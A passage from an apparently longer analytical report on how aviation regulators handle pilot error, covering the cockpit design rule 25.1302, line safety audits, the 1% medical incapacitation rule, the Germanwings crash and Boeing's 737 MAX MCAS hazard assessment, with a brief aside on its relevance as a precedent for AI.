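The first three paragraphs are meant to make errors less likely. Paragraph (d) starts from the assumption that well-trained pilots using well-designed equipment will still make them. It requires the equipment to help the crew with error management, meaning that they can detect an error, recover from it or limit its effect. EASA's 2007 guidance accepts any of the following:

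- The crew can notice the error or recover from it. Some systems show a changed flight plan as a draft, so that pilots can check it before they activate it, and others have an "undo" function.
- The effects are evident to the crew, and the aircraft can still fly and land safely.
- A guard, interlock or request for confirmation discourages the error. Many aircraft have guards over the switches that disconnect the generator drives, because a crew cannot reconnect a drive in flight.
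- The system's own logic or tolerance of faults prevents the error from having an effect. A radio, for example, may refuse a frequency that does not exist.

EASA listed these in a rough order of preference, with noticing an error and recovering from it ahead of blocking it. This may be because, as EASA warned, too many guards and confirmations can stop pilots from using their judgement in situations the designer did not foresee. Crews may also find ways around protections that become a nuisance.

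Both regulators originally required error management only "to the extent practicable". The phrase allows error management to be limited for reasons of cost, but also of safety. For example, guards and interlocks on engine shutdown controls prevent accidental use, but too many of them might stop a crew from shutting down a burning engine in time.

EASA's Amendment 28 of 2023 replaced the rule's guidance and also changed its wording. The amended paragraph (d) appears to drop "to the extent practicable" and simply requires that equipment enable the crew to manage errors. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25*, which proposed the amendment, gives experience from service and from certification projects as the general reason for its changes. The version of the American rule current in August 2026 keeps the phrase, according to *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* in the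 eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. The European requirement is now stricter on paper, although an official in either system still has to judge how much error management is enough.

### The errors that designers may ignore

Paragraph (d) covers errors that regulators can reasonably expect in service, either because pilots have made them with similar equipment or because general knowledge of human performance makes them foreseeable. It also leaves some conduct out. EASA did this mostly with one phrase, allowing the designer to assume that the crew is "acting in good faith", and explained the phrase in its guidance. The FAA wrote a list into the rule:

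| Conduct | EASA, 2007 | FAA, 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of skill in flying by hand | Excluded in the rule | Excluded in the rule |
| Malicious acts | Excluded through "good faith" | Excluded by name in the rule |
| Disregard for safety | Excluded through "good faith" if the disregard is "obvious" | Excluded in the rule if reckless and "substantial" |
| Violence or threats | Excluded in the guidance | Excluded in the rule, including acts under duress |
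| Deliberate acts that are well meant but wrong | Can be covered, according to the guidance | Can be covered, according to the guidance |

The FAA's advisory circular on the section, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), which shares its title with the final rule, states that the American and European versions have the same intent and would have the same effect. Officials would still reach their decisions differently. An honest pilot who knowingly skips a step falls under the American rule unless one of the listed exclusions applies. Under the European rule, the official has to decide what counts as good faith, with only non-binding guidance to define it.

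Two manufacturers objected to the FAA's example in the table's last row, a crew that ignores a genuine warning because they take it for a false alarm. Cessna argued that this was not an error the designer should have to help the crew detect, since the pilots ignore the warning on purpose, and suggested concentrating on reducing false alarms. Mitsubishi wanted the example deleted. The FAA kept it because frequent false alarms may teach pilots to disregard a real warning. A pilot's deliberate act can therefore be a design-related error for which the designer still has some responsibility.

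Regulators thought it unreasonable to expect designers to anticipate and prevent malice, and they deal with deliberate harm by pilots mainly outside the design rules. Section 25.1302 lets the manufacturer assume that pilots act in good faith, without any means of checking. This limits the section's value as a precedent for AI, because good faith is itself a disposition.

#### American Airlines Flight 587

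The exclusion for hand-flying also has a drawback. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, another Airbus A300-600, flew into the wake of a larger aircraft shortly after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side until the loads tore off the tail fin. All 260 people on board died, as did five on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, blamed his unnecessary and excessive use of the pedals, and found that the design of the rudder system and the airline's training had contributed. At that speed, a pilot could command all the available rudder by moving the pedals little more than an inch.

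In 2006 the NTSB used Flight 587 as one of four cases in a study (SR-06/02) of how the FAA certifies safety-critical systems. The accident did not fit the usual analysis of failures under section 25.1309, because no system had failed before the pilot overloaded the structure. The NTSB recommended that the FAA extend its guidance on that section to include structural failures and failures in the interaction between people and aircraft.

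For Section 25.1302, by contrast, the FAA's 2013 guidance calls for methods "separate and distinct from" system safety assessments, as EASA's had done. Paragraph (d) would probably not have covered the first officer's error in any case, since the FAA interprets its exclusion as applying to a pilot's proficiency with the main roll, pitch, yaw and thrust controls. The FAA considers other rules adequate for such errors. The pedals of Flight 587 give reason to doubt that skill can be separated so neatly from design, because a very sensitive control can make a clumsy reaction dangerous.

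Keeping the two analyses apart also leaves an inconsistency. Section 25.1302 requires a manufacturer to assume that pilots will make mistakes, while crew credit lets it assume in its safety assessment that they will not. The two assumptions are consistent only if section 25.1302 makes errors rare or harmless enough to leave out of the safety assessment.

### Finding compliance without an error rate

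Both regulators still see no reliable way to predict the probability of crew errors, or all the sequences of events that might involve them. A manufacturer may nevertheless propose a quantitative approach if it shows that the approach is valid, and an industry method for predicting errors appeared in 2024. But manufacturers normally rely on other kinds of evidence, and how much they need depends on how unfamiliar and complicated the equipment is.

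Officials and the manufacturer decide how much scrutiny each feature needs by considering its novelty, complexity and integration. A feature can be novel because it uses new technology, puts an old system to a new use, or changes how the system is operated. Complexity is judged from the pilot's point of view, for example by the number of items on a screen or steps in a task. Integration is how much the feature depends on other systems or affects them. A simple new feature needs less scrutiny than a complicated new one, but EASA adds in its 2023 guidance that a completely new feature may need a high level of scrutiny even if it is neither complex nor closely integrated.

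Unlike development assurance for software, this scale does not depend on severity, so a novel control may get close attention even if misusing it would have only moderate consequences. Scaling by novelty makes sense when the main worry is not yet knowing what mistakes people will make. However, a familiar feature with a known weakness could get too little attention, so the guidance also calls for manufacturers to use service experience to identify common errors.

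#### One new control, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace an autopilot's descent knob with a touchscreen. The example is invented, but the steps come from the regulators' guidance.

The manufacturer first has to describe what the screen is for and what the pilot does with it, which is to choose between a rate and an angle of descent, enter a value and check the result. A claim that the screen will "enhance situation awareness" would be too vague. The manufacturer also has to identify the other information the pilot will need and any assumptions it makes about the pilot's abilities.

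The touchscreen calls for close scrutiny because it is a new way to operate the autopilot, has more than one mode, and affects several displays. The manufacturer then draws up a matrix pairing each feature with the requirements that apply to it. The labels must be clear, the screen must be within reach, the current mode must be obvious, and a pilot who enters a value in the wrong mode must be able to notice and correct the mistake. For each pair, the manufacturer proposes a way to show compliance and seeks the regulator's agreement.

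For parts of the panel that have not changed, the manufacturer may only need to describe their similarity to an approved design. But two features that worked well in different cockpits may be incompatible in one. Drawings and computer models can show whether pilots between 1.58 and 1.91 metres tall can reach the screen, and a mock-up lets people try it. The FAA does not accept analysis alone as evidence that a new type of control works in adverse conditions, so the manufacturer has to test whether a pilot can hit the right part of the screen in turbulence, and in gloves if pilots are likely to wear them. If pilots may operate the control while looking elsewhere, they should also be able to feel what they are doing.

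The next stage takes place in a simulator. The pilots know how to use the screen, but nobody tells them what will happen. Late in an approach, a controller changes their instructions, and they have to set a new descent quickly. Observers watch for wrong entries and for signs of difficulty short of an error, such as hesitation or an odd way of doing the task. Afterwards they interview the pilots about what they intended. EASA does not accept questionnaires alone, because pilots are not always aware of their own errors.

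Suppose two of the five pilots enter an angle while the screen is set to a rate, and one of them does not notice. The manufacturer has to record the type of error, its consequences, who detected it and how, whether anyone recovered from it, and the possible causes. It might then display the mode beside the number in larger letters and show the resulting flight path before the pilot confirms the entry. Another round of trials would show whether the change helped. EASA says a single exercise at the end of development is generally not sufficient, and suggests manufacturers start early, when changes are easier.

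Regulators call the work described so far "evaluations", which the manufacturer can run itself on unfinished equipment. A test, by contrast, requires equipment that matches the design submitted for approval, and an official attends. Flight tests are the most realistic, but they are poorly suited to studying rare or dangerous situations, because a crew cannot safely cause a severe failure or choose the weather. Their usual purpose is to confirm simulator results.

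#### What a handful of pilots can show

EASA's 2023 guidance gives three to five as the usual number of pilots in a series of trials, and rules out relying on one. This is enough to find some problems and far too few to measure an error rate. If a layout misled one pilot in three, the chance that at least one of five pilots would be caught out is

1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87

If it misled one pilot in a hundred, the trial would have only about a 0.05 chance of revealing the problem. Even if none of the five pilots made an error, the true error rate could be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A trial of this size therefore provides almost no evidence on whether crews would meet the requirement in the earlier worked example, which was to fail no more than once in 2,000 occurrences.

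The regulators consider it infeasible to set a limit on how often errors may occur in such trials. If no pilot makes a mistake, the scenarios may have been too easy. If several do, the cause may be a bad design, an unrealistically hard scenario or too little training. Evaluators can learn more from a few pilots by also looking for hesitation and confusion, which should be more common than errors. Even so, the method depends on the scenario writers' skill, and a trial cannot reveal a difficulty that none of its scenarios provokes.

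The guidance does use error rates for some narrower questions. A manufacturer that labels a control with an icon should show that pilots are as quick and accurate with it as with a text label, or that the difference does no harm. EASA's 2007 text also mentions error rates in judging whether a control is too far from the display it affects. These uses compare two designs for the same task, which takes far less data than estimating how often pilots will err in service. Many of the conditions that make a laboratory unrealistic also affect both designs alike. As with the nuclear error probabilities, measurement can therefore help to choose the better of two designs even when it cannot give a usable absolute rate.

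The final decision is a judgement, and in 2013 few people were qualified to make it. The FAA often delegates findings of compliance to approved individuals or to staff at the manufacturers. It had no such arrangement for human factors, and Cessna feared delays while companies waited for the agency's own specialists. The FAA answered that it would limit delegation until it and the delegates had more experience with the rule. That was a reasonable precaution for criteria so open to interpretation.

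### Training as a substitute for better design

In its 2007 guidance, EASA also acknowledged that regulators had sometimes approved design features they knew contributed to crew error, on the grounds that training or procedures would reduce the risk. It wrote, "We now know that this can often be an inappropriate approach." The FAA repeated the point in 2013. Neither agency named the designs, so their statements don't show how common the practice was or which accidents it affected.

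The regulators wanted a balance between design, training and procedures, but gave no formula for striking it. If a pilot misunderstands a controller's instruction, for example, it does not follow that every aircraft needs a system that sends instructions as text. Complete protection through design may be impracticable and may create new risks.

Training therefore remains an accepted remedy. Under EASA's 2023 guidance, a manufacturer that finds a problem in a trial may recommend changing the design, changing procedures or training, or doing both. It may also conclude that no action is necessary. A manufacturer has an incentive to choose training when a redesign would be late and expensive, and the guidance relies on officials to notice when training is a poor choice.

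Cessna told the FAA that manufacturers nearly always seek approval for an aircraft before anyone has accepted a training programme for it, and in some cases before they have chosen a training provider. The FAA replied that manufacturers need only document new, complex or highly integrated features, and new design assumptions, that could affect training time or crew procedures. Those assumptions then go to the officials responsible for pilot qualification. So the approval of the cockpit depends partly on training that may not yet exist and that other people will have to design and deliver.

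## Licensing, training and monitoring, and the numbers used there

Crew credit and section 25.1302 both assume qualified pilots. States license the pilots, and under international standards a pilot may use a licence only while remaining competent and having enough recent experience. Airlines train their pilots, monitor how they fly, and test them at regular intervals, largely in simulators. The examiner judges whether a pilot meets the standard and does not estimate how often that pilot would mishandle an engine failure in service.

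Standard operating procedures set out who does what in the cockpit. One pilot flies while the other monitors, and they check each other's important actions, such as setting a new altitude on the autopilot. This works only if a junior pilot is willing to correct a senior one. In 1979, after a series of accidents caused partly by authoritarian captains, NASA held a workshop on the problem. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) recounts how crew resource management (CRM) grew out of that workshop. CRM is training in communication, leadership, teamwork, decision-making and handling workload. The first courses tried to change individual attitudes. By the late 1990s, the training centred on error management. Since the early 2000s, courses have also taught crews to anticipate threats, which are difficulties from outside the crew, such as a storm or a late change of runway.

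Regulators require CRM training, but there is little evidence that it makes flying safer. Two large reviews, which also covered other industries, found that trainees liked the training and reported better attitudes and behaviour, but neither could determine whether organisations became safer. Pollitt and colleagues describe complaints that some airlines have reduced CRM to a box-ticking exercise, with passive lectures or online modules. The training may well help, but a manufacturer that relies on it to make up for a confusing display cannot say how much it helps.

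### Counting errors on ordinary flights

Airlines monitor everyday flying partly through recorded flight data, which can show, for example, that a crew approached a runway too fast. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999) point out in *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations* that the data reliably show what happened but not why. To learn more, some airlines put observers in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit.

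This practice began in 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots used their CRM training on ordinary flights. Existing checks could not measure this well, because pilots know an examiner is assessing them. Researchers from the University of Texas and observers from the airline watched more than 450 flights. The method became the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), and in 1996 Continental Airlines ran the first audit that also recorded threats and errors.

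Many of LOSA's rules exist to discourage pilots from performing for the observer. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) lists the main ones. Observers don't record names, dates or flight numbers, and most of them are ordinary pilots from the same airline. Any crew can refuse to take part, and a large number of refusals is a reason to suspend the audit. Management and the pilots' association sign an agreement that no one will be disciplined for what an observer sees. After more than 2,200 flights, the organisers knew of no pilot who had been disciplined on that basis.

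These rules probably reduce the pretence, but they don't measure how much remains. An airline could test for the rest by comparing observed flights with recorder data from unobserved ones, though only for errors a recorder picks up.

The most detailed published figures come from 4,532 flights that observers watched in 25 audits between 2002 and 2006. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports 13,675 errors, or about three per flight. About 80 per cent of flights had at least one. Crews mismanaged about a quarter of the errors, meaning they led to another error (6 per cent of all errors) or put the aircraft in an undesired state (19 per cent), such as the wrong speed or the wrong taxiway. Roughly a third of all flights entered such a state.

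Crews failed to notice, or did not respond to, about 45 per cent of their errors. Only 25 per cent of errors had a bad outcome, so at least a fifth of all errors got no response and did no harm. LOSA classifies errors as well managed or mismanaged based on their outcome, regardless of the crew's response, so its figure for well-managed errors includes some that were harmless by luck.

#### Deliberate departures from procedure

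Observers also record when pilots break procedures on purpose. By 2013 the LOSA archive held more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines, and 49 per cent of the flights included at least one intentional departure from procedure. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) gives examples such as running a checklist from memory or continuing a landing when the rules require the crew to abandon it. In one case, a captain told his first officer to ignore an air traffic controller's speed instruction and never told the controller.

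Crews that never intentionally broke a rule during a flight made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors. The average was 3.9 for crews that did so once and 7.5 for crews that did so twice or more, although all three groups faced about the same number of threats. A careless or tired crew might break more rules and also make more mistakes, so this does not prove that breaking one rule causes other mistakes.

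The observers have to infer intent from behaviour. James Klinect, who runs the organisation that conducts the audits, conceded that "we can't get in the guy's head". If a pilot misses the same callout four or five times in one phase of flight, the observer records a single intentional error. Sometimes the crew discusses breaking a procedure in front of the observer. Most of these shortcuts are compatible with the good-faith assumption in the cockpit design rules. However, they show that well-meaning pilots do not always follow the written procedure, and crew credit often relies on a response described in the flight manual.

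#### What airlines do with the figures

Airlines use LOSA figures to decide what to fix. At one airline, a first audit led to five targets for improvement, and a second measured the results, which Klinect, in *LOSA Data Analysis*, presents:

| Measure | First audit | Second audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flights with a speed deviation | 18% | 6% |
| Flights with an unstable approach | 11% | 4% |
| Flights with a checklist error | 50% | 24% |
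| Air traffic control threats that led to a crew error | 22% | 13% |
| Errors that the crew missed or did not respond to | 38% | 61% |

The first four measures improved and the last got much worse. The last may have worsened because crews had stopped making their more obvious errors, so a larger share of the remaining ones were hard to notice. Even without an explanation, the result is useful to an airline because it shows what to investigate next.

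The figures would be much less useful in a certification calculation. LOSA's figure for sudden malfunctions is the closest it comes to the quantity that a safety assessment would need. In the 2013 archive, crews mismanaged 16 per cent of these malfunctions, meaning that the malfunction led to a crew error. But most of them are far less serious than the malfunctions where crew credit matters most. In one of Klinect's examples, a warning light came on for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground. The crew failed to run the required checklist, took off with the light on and landed safely.

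Dangerous failures are too rare for LOSA to measure how crews respond to them. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, observers would probably not see it in 20,000 two-hour flights. A LOSA error rate is also an average over many kinds of error, from omitted callouts to bad landings, while a fault tree needs the chance of one specific mistake in one specific situation. So although airlines collect many crew error rates, manufacturers do not use them in the calculations for section 25.1309.

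### The 1% rule for pilots' health

Aviation medicine does set a numerical limit for one human failing, medical incapacitation. Under the "1% rule", a pilot whose predicted risk of incapacitation exceeds 1 per cent a year should not fly in an airliner's two-pilot crew. In 1973 Ian Anderson, later Canada's director of civil aviation medicine, proposed that doctors should accept about the same level of risk as aeronautical engineers did. *Assessing aeromedical risk* (Gray, Bron and colleagues, 2019) traces the rule from that proposal to a British workshop on aviation cardiology, where Hugh Tunstall-Pedoe proposed 1 per cent.

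*Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of the medical manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, sets out the arithmetic. It starts with a target of no more than one fatal accident from any cause in ten million flying hours. Human failure may account for a tenth of that, and medical incapacitation for a tenth of human failure:

10⁻⁷ × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour

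The rule assumes that an incapacitated pilot endangers the aircraft only near the ground, during the first and last three minutes of a one-hour flight. That is a tenth of the flight. During those minutes, it assumes that the other pilot fails to take over safely one time in a hundred. So only one incapacitation in a thousand causes a fatal accident:

1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000

Each pilot may therefore have an incapacitation rate a thousand times higher than the target for accidents, which is 10⁻⁶ per hour. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the annual risk is

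10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ≈ 0.009

or roughly 1 per cent. The calculation covers one pilot. If both pilots are at the limit, the chance that one of them is incapacitated doubles, and so does the expected rate of fatal accidents.

The shares of one tenth are targets and do not describe how accidents happen. According to the same ICAO chapter, most accidents result from human failure of some sort. Like the hundred catastrophic conditions in the derivation of the engineering limit, the shares are a convenient way to divide up a total.

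#### A measured failure rate for the second pilot

An experiment supports the assumption about the second pilot. In 1984 the medical director of a British airline reported on more than 1,300 simulated incapacitations, which examiners had staged at critical moments during pilots' routine simulator checks. About 500 of them included another major aircraft failure at the same time. In the other 800, the incapacitation was the only problem, and one in 400 of those ended in a simulated crash.

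A rate of 1 in 400 implies only about two crashes, so the true rate in the simulator could have been as high as 1 in 110 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. ICAO uses 1 in 100 because pilots in a simulator may be expecting trouble, not because of this statistical uncertainty. Allowing for that expectation is sensible, but nobody has measured how large the allowance should be.

The FAA considers figures of this kind infeasible in a system safety assessment. This one was feasible partly because it did not have to be very precise. A few hundred trials can support a claim of one failure in a hundred, whereas the earlier worked example needed about 6,000. The second pilot also has much the same job whatever the illness, so one experiment can cover many medical conditions. For the other half of the calculation, doctors can use clinical studies, such as those measuring how often people have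 another heart attack after recovering from the first. The chance of illness also doesn't depend on whether the aircraft is near the ground.

The medical rule has the same 10⁻⁹ target as the engineering guideline, but it includes a one-in-a-hundred chance that the second pilot fails, whereas crew credit assumes no failures.

*Refreshing the "1% Rule"* (Greenhaw and Tvaryanas, 2023) recalculated the result for the FAA, which had not used the rule. It assumed two-hour flights, with the critical part taking up 3 per cent of flying time. If the second pilot fails to take over one time in a hundred, a pilot with a 1 per cent annual risk of incapacitation causes about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal accidents per hour, well within the target. On these assumptions, the highest annual risk that meets the target is about 2.8 per cent. With the failure rate of 1 in 400 found in the simulator experiment, that limit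 rises to 11.4 per cent. A fourfold change in one uncertain input could therefore determine whether many pilots keep their jobs. The paper suggested that the FAA consider repeating the experiment with industry.

Experience supports the importance of the second pilot, though not the exact figure. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that ten medical events among Australian civil pilots had led to fatal accidents, all on flights with only one pilot. But both pilots can fall ill from the same cause. In surveys of more than 3,000 airline pilots, about 30 per cent said they had been incapacitated in flight, most often by stomach or bowel trouble. ICAO therefore recommends that the pilots eat separate meals.

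In *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots* (2009), Evans, then ICAO's chief of aviation medicine, argued that putting a number on acceptable risk reduces the influence of "eminent opinion" and makes decisions more consistent. He also warned that many diseases do not lend themselves to numerical analysis, "especially psychiatry".

### Error probabilities for air traffic controllers

European air traffic control went further than aircraft certification by adopting human error probabilities. Its safety cases had to quantify risks, and its safety depends heavily on people. Kirwan, Gibson and Hickling (2008), in *Human error data collection*, concluded that the industry needed a formal way to estimate human reliability, which nuclear power already had, and began by collecting error data.

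The resulting method is Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA), developed with EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation. Like THERP, it takes a standard error probability for each type of task and adjusts it for the working conditions. In *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, Gibson and Kirwan tried it in three real safety cases, one of which concerned a landing guidance system.

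Controllers repeat many of the same tasks every day, so their errors are easier to count than pilots' responses to a rare failure. But the requirement to quantify controller error came before the method for doing it. This is a reason to be cautious about the FAA's claim that crew error cannot feasibly be quantified, because feasibility depends partly on whether a regulator insists on an estimate and how much uncertainty it will accept. CARA does not remove that uncertainty, since analysts still have to judge which task type fits and how far to adjust its probability.

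*Human Cognition Modeling in Air Traffic Management Safety Assessment* (Blom, Daams and Nijhuis, 2001) presents a mathematical model of a controller handling en route aircraft, which lets analysts estimate accident risk and workload together. The FAA has also studied landings on closely spaced parallel runways by simulating one aircraft turning towards another and timing the responses of controllers and pilots. In this scenario the danger and the correct response are well defined, and an analyst can use the response times to calculate how close the aircraft will come to each other.

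### Deliberate harm: Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The calculation behind the 1% rule does not work for a deliberate crash. It assumes that incapacitation strikes at random, so that nine times out of ten the aircraft is at a safe height and the other pilot has time to take over. A pilot who intends to crash can choose the moment. The calculation also assumes that the incapacitated pilot does not resist, whereas Lubitz waited until he was alone and then kept the captain out of the cockpit. An analyst could estimate from past cases how often pilots crash deliberately, but that would not show which pilot is dangerous or how well a safeguard would work against someone trying to defeat it.

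The medical system had relied heavily on pilots to report their own problems. *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), from the French accident investigation agency BEA, shows how this failed. On 10 March, two weeks before the crash, a doctor referred Lubitz for psychiatric hospital treatment because of a possible psychosis. Lubitz did not declare his condition. He gave the airline some of his sick notes but withheld others, and he flew during periods covered by the withheld notes, including on the day of the crash. None of the many doctors he had seen told the authorities, according to CBS News' *Report on crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 released*.

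The investigators recommended clearer rules on when doctors should break confidentiality to protect the public, and closer monitoring of pilots with a history of psychological problems. DW's *Germanwings crash* notes that they did not call for regular psychiatric tests for all pilots. According to AVweb's *Germanwings Report*, they also wanted airlines to offer confidential peer support and insurance against loss of income. These two measures address a pilot's reasons for hiding an illness. Like LOSA's promise of no discipline, they are meant to get honest information by making honesty less risky. They are more likely to help a pilot who is ill and afraid of losing a career than to expose one who has already decided to do harm.

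In 2016 EASA advised airlines to set up support programmes and to review how they screened pilots for psychological and security risks. In 2018 the European Union adopted rules requiring that pilots undergo a psychological assessment before they start flying for an airline and that they have access to a support programme.

The most direct measure was to keep two people in the cockpit. Three days after the crash, EASA (2015) recommended that airlines have at least two authorised people there at all times, or take equivalent precautions. When one pilot leaves, a member of the cabin crew can come in and at least be able to open the door from inside. In July 2016, after consulting the industry, EASA relaxed the advice and let each airline decide based on its own risk assessment. On 18 May 2026, EASA (2026) revised the bulletin again to reinstate the recommendation for two people at all times.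 It reasoned that such procedures can mitigate the risk, but did not estimate the probability of malice. Deliberate crashes are so rare that the years between the two revisions could not have shown whether leaving the choice to airlines had made flying more dangerous.

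## 2012 to 2020: the Boeing 737 MAX and a wrong assumption about pilots

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused a flight control function to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had considered what would happen if this function activated when it should not, and had counted on the pilots to stop it.

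Three inquiries examined how Boeing and the FAA came to accept that. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) focuses on the assumption about pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team the FAA assembled from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which is the harshest of the three and draws most on Boeing's internal records.

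### What MCAS did and how it grew

The 737 MAX is an update of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than its predecessor's, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (AOA) was high. The AOA is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and the wing stalls if that angle gets too large. To counter the nose-up tendency, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function of the flight control computer that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

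MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured AOA was above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the AOA reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. They could also cut electric power to the stabiliser with two cutout switches and then move it by turning a wheel by hand.

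The aircraft had an AOA sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one and did not compare the two. The FAA's *737 MAX RTS Preliminary Summary* (2021) lists the reliance on a single sensor and MCAS's repeated commands first among the safety issues.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, it found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably when approaching a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 it extended MCAS to those conditions. The JATR's chairman, Christopher Hart, said MCAS had changed from "a relatively benign system" to a much more aggressive one.

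According to the JATR, Boeing based its system safety assessment on a version of the MCAS requirements that contained only high-speed values, and did not update it for the two versions that followed before the FAA certified the aircraft. Boeing considered high speed to be the critical case, so it saw no need for a revision. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator after the 2016 change and left the severity classes unchanged. But the JATR found no documented safety analysis of the later software, and Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that its hazard table still contained preliminary limits on MCAS's authority.

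Boeing also had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. The House committee found that in 2013 employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing function called speed trim, because emphasising that it was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". On the morning that managers approved extending MCAS to low speed, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the extension, and the committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew.

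### The hazard assessment, step by step

Boeing assessed severity before probability, as is usual. Its functional hazard assessment listed the failure condition "uncommanded MCAS", in which MCAS moves the stabiliser when it should not. The case most relevant to the accidents was movement to the full extent of MCAS's authority.

To judge the severity, Boeing put pilots in an engineering simulator and moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded regardless of the cause. It therefore did not simulate a false AOA reading or any other specific fault that could trigger MCAS.

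Boeing made four assumptions about the crew, which it used for flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for instance by retrimming.
- Trained crews follow the memorised procedure for the failure.

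The FAA's 1988 circular had listed similar points as conditions that a manufacturer must meet to get crew credit. Boeing assumed these conditions were met, and its simulator sessions tested them only for a stabiliser that moved on its own.

"Immediately" meant within about four seconds. FAA guidance often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. The JATR points out that this guidance tells pilots on test flights to wait that long before they start to recover. Manufacturers had used this minimum delay as the longest an airline pilot would take to respond. The JATR found no studies to support the figures. The three-second figure dates from 1968 or earlier, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. NASA had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected.

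In four seconds, at the rate MCAS used, the stabiliser would move

0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds ≈ 1.1 degrees

Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that without difficulty, and on this basis classed the failure condition as major.

#### What the class allowed

The NTSB describes the permitted likelihood of a major condition only as "remote", which under FAA guidance means about 10⁻⁵ or less per flight hour. Boeing then had to show that the equipment supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major condition, which allow a single failure to cause such a condition.

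Without the crew's help, the same failure would destroy the aircraft. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer for the 737 MAX, told the House committee that he had always known a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. Crew credit therefore made a very large difference to the hardware:

| | If the crew responds as Boeing assumed | If the crew does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
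| Severity | Major | Catastrophic |
| Guideline per flight hour | About 10⁻⁵ or less | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
| May one sensor failure cause it? | Yes | No |

For a wider range of flight conditions, Boeing classed an MCAS failure as hazardous, which set a probability limit of 10⁻⁷. Boeing met that limit partly by including a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so the system itself needed to achieve only 10⁻⁴. The JATR considered this a non-standard use of the one-in-a-thousand figure, which the FAA had meant for choosing flight test cases.

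#### The ten-second result

The severity class depended on how quickly the pilot responded, and Boeing had early evidence of this. An internal email of 1 November 2012 described a simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to uncommanded MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". A 2015 Boeing document gave the typical reaction time as about four seconds, and stated that a reaction time of more than ten seconds made the failure catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding.

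The House committee treats the ten seconds as the test pilot's genuine reaction time, but the 2015 document uses the phrase "slow reaction time scenario", which could also describe a deliberate delay. In either case, the session showed that about six extra seconds could turn a major failure condition into a catastrophic one, for which the permitted probability is 10,000 times lower. If the reaction was genuine, it also showed that even a skilled pilot in a simulator could be too slow. The session took place before Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds.

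Boeing repeated the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of having told the FAA. Crew credit also left the safety assessment with no obvious way to account for an occasional slow pilot.

### The sensor failure left out of the analysis

Another internal Boeing analysis looked at combinations of failures across the whole aircraft. For the AOA sensors, it examined only the worst combination, in which one sensor had stopped working and the other gave a false reading. That combination was already catastrophic before MCAS existed, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. A false reading from one sensor alone was far more likely, and it had been a milder fault on earlier 737s. MCAS made this fault much more dangerous, but no one analysed it again.

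The rules for modified aircraft made this easier to miss. They focus on what has changed and whatever the change affects. MCAS depended on the AOA sensors, but the sensors had not changed and MCAS did not affect them. The JATR recommended that regulators extend the rules to cover parts that affect a change.

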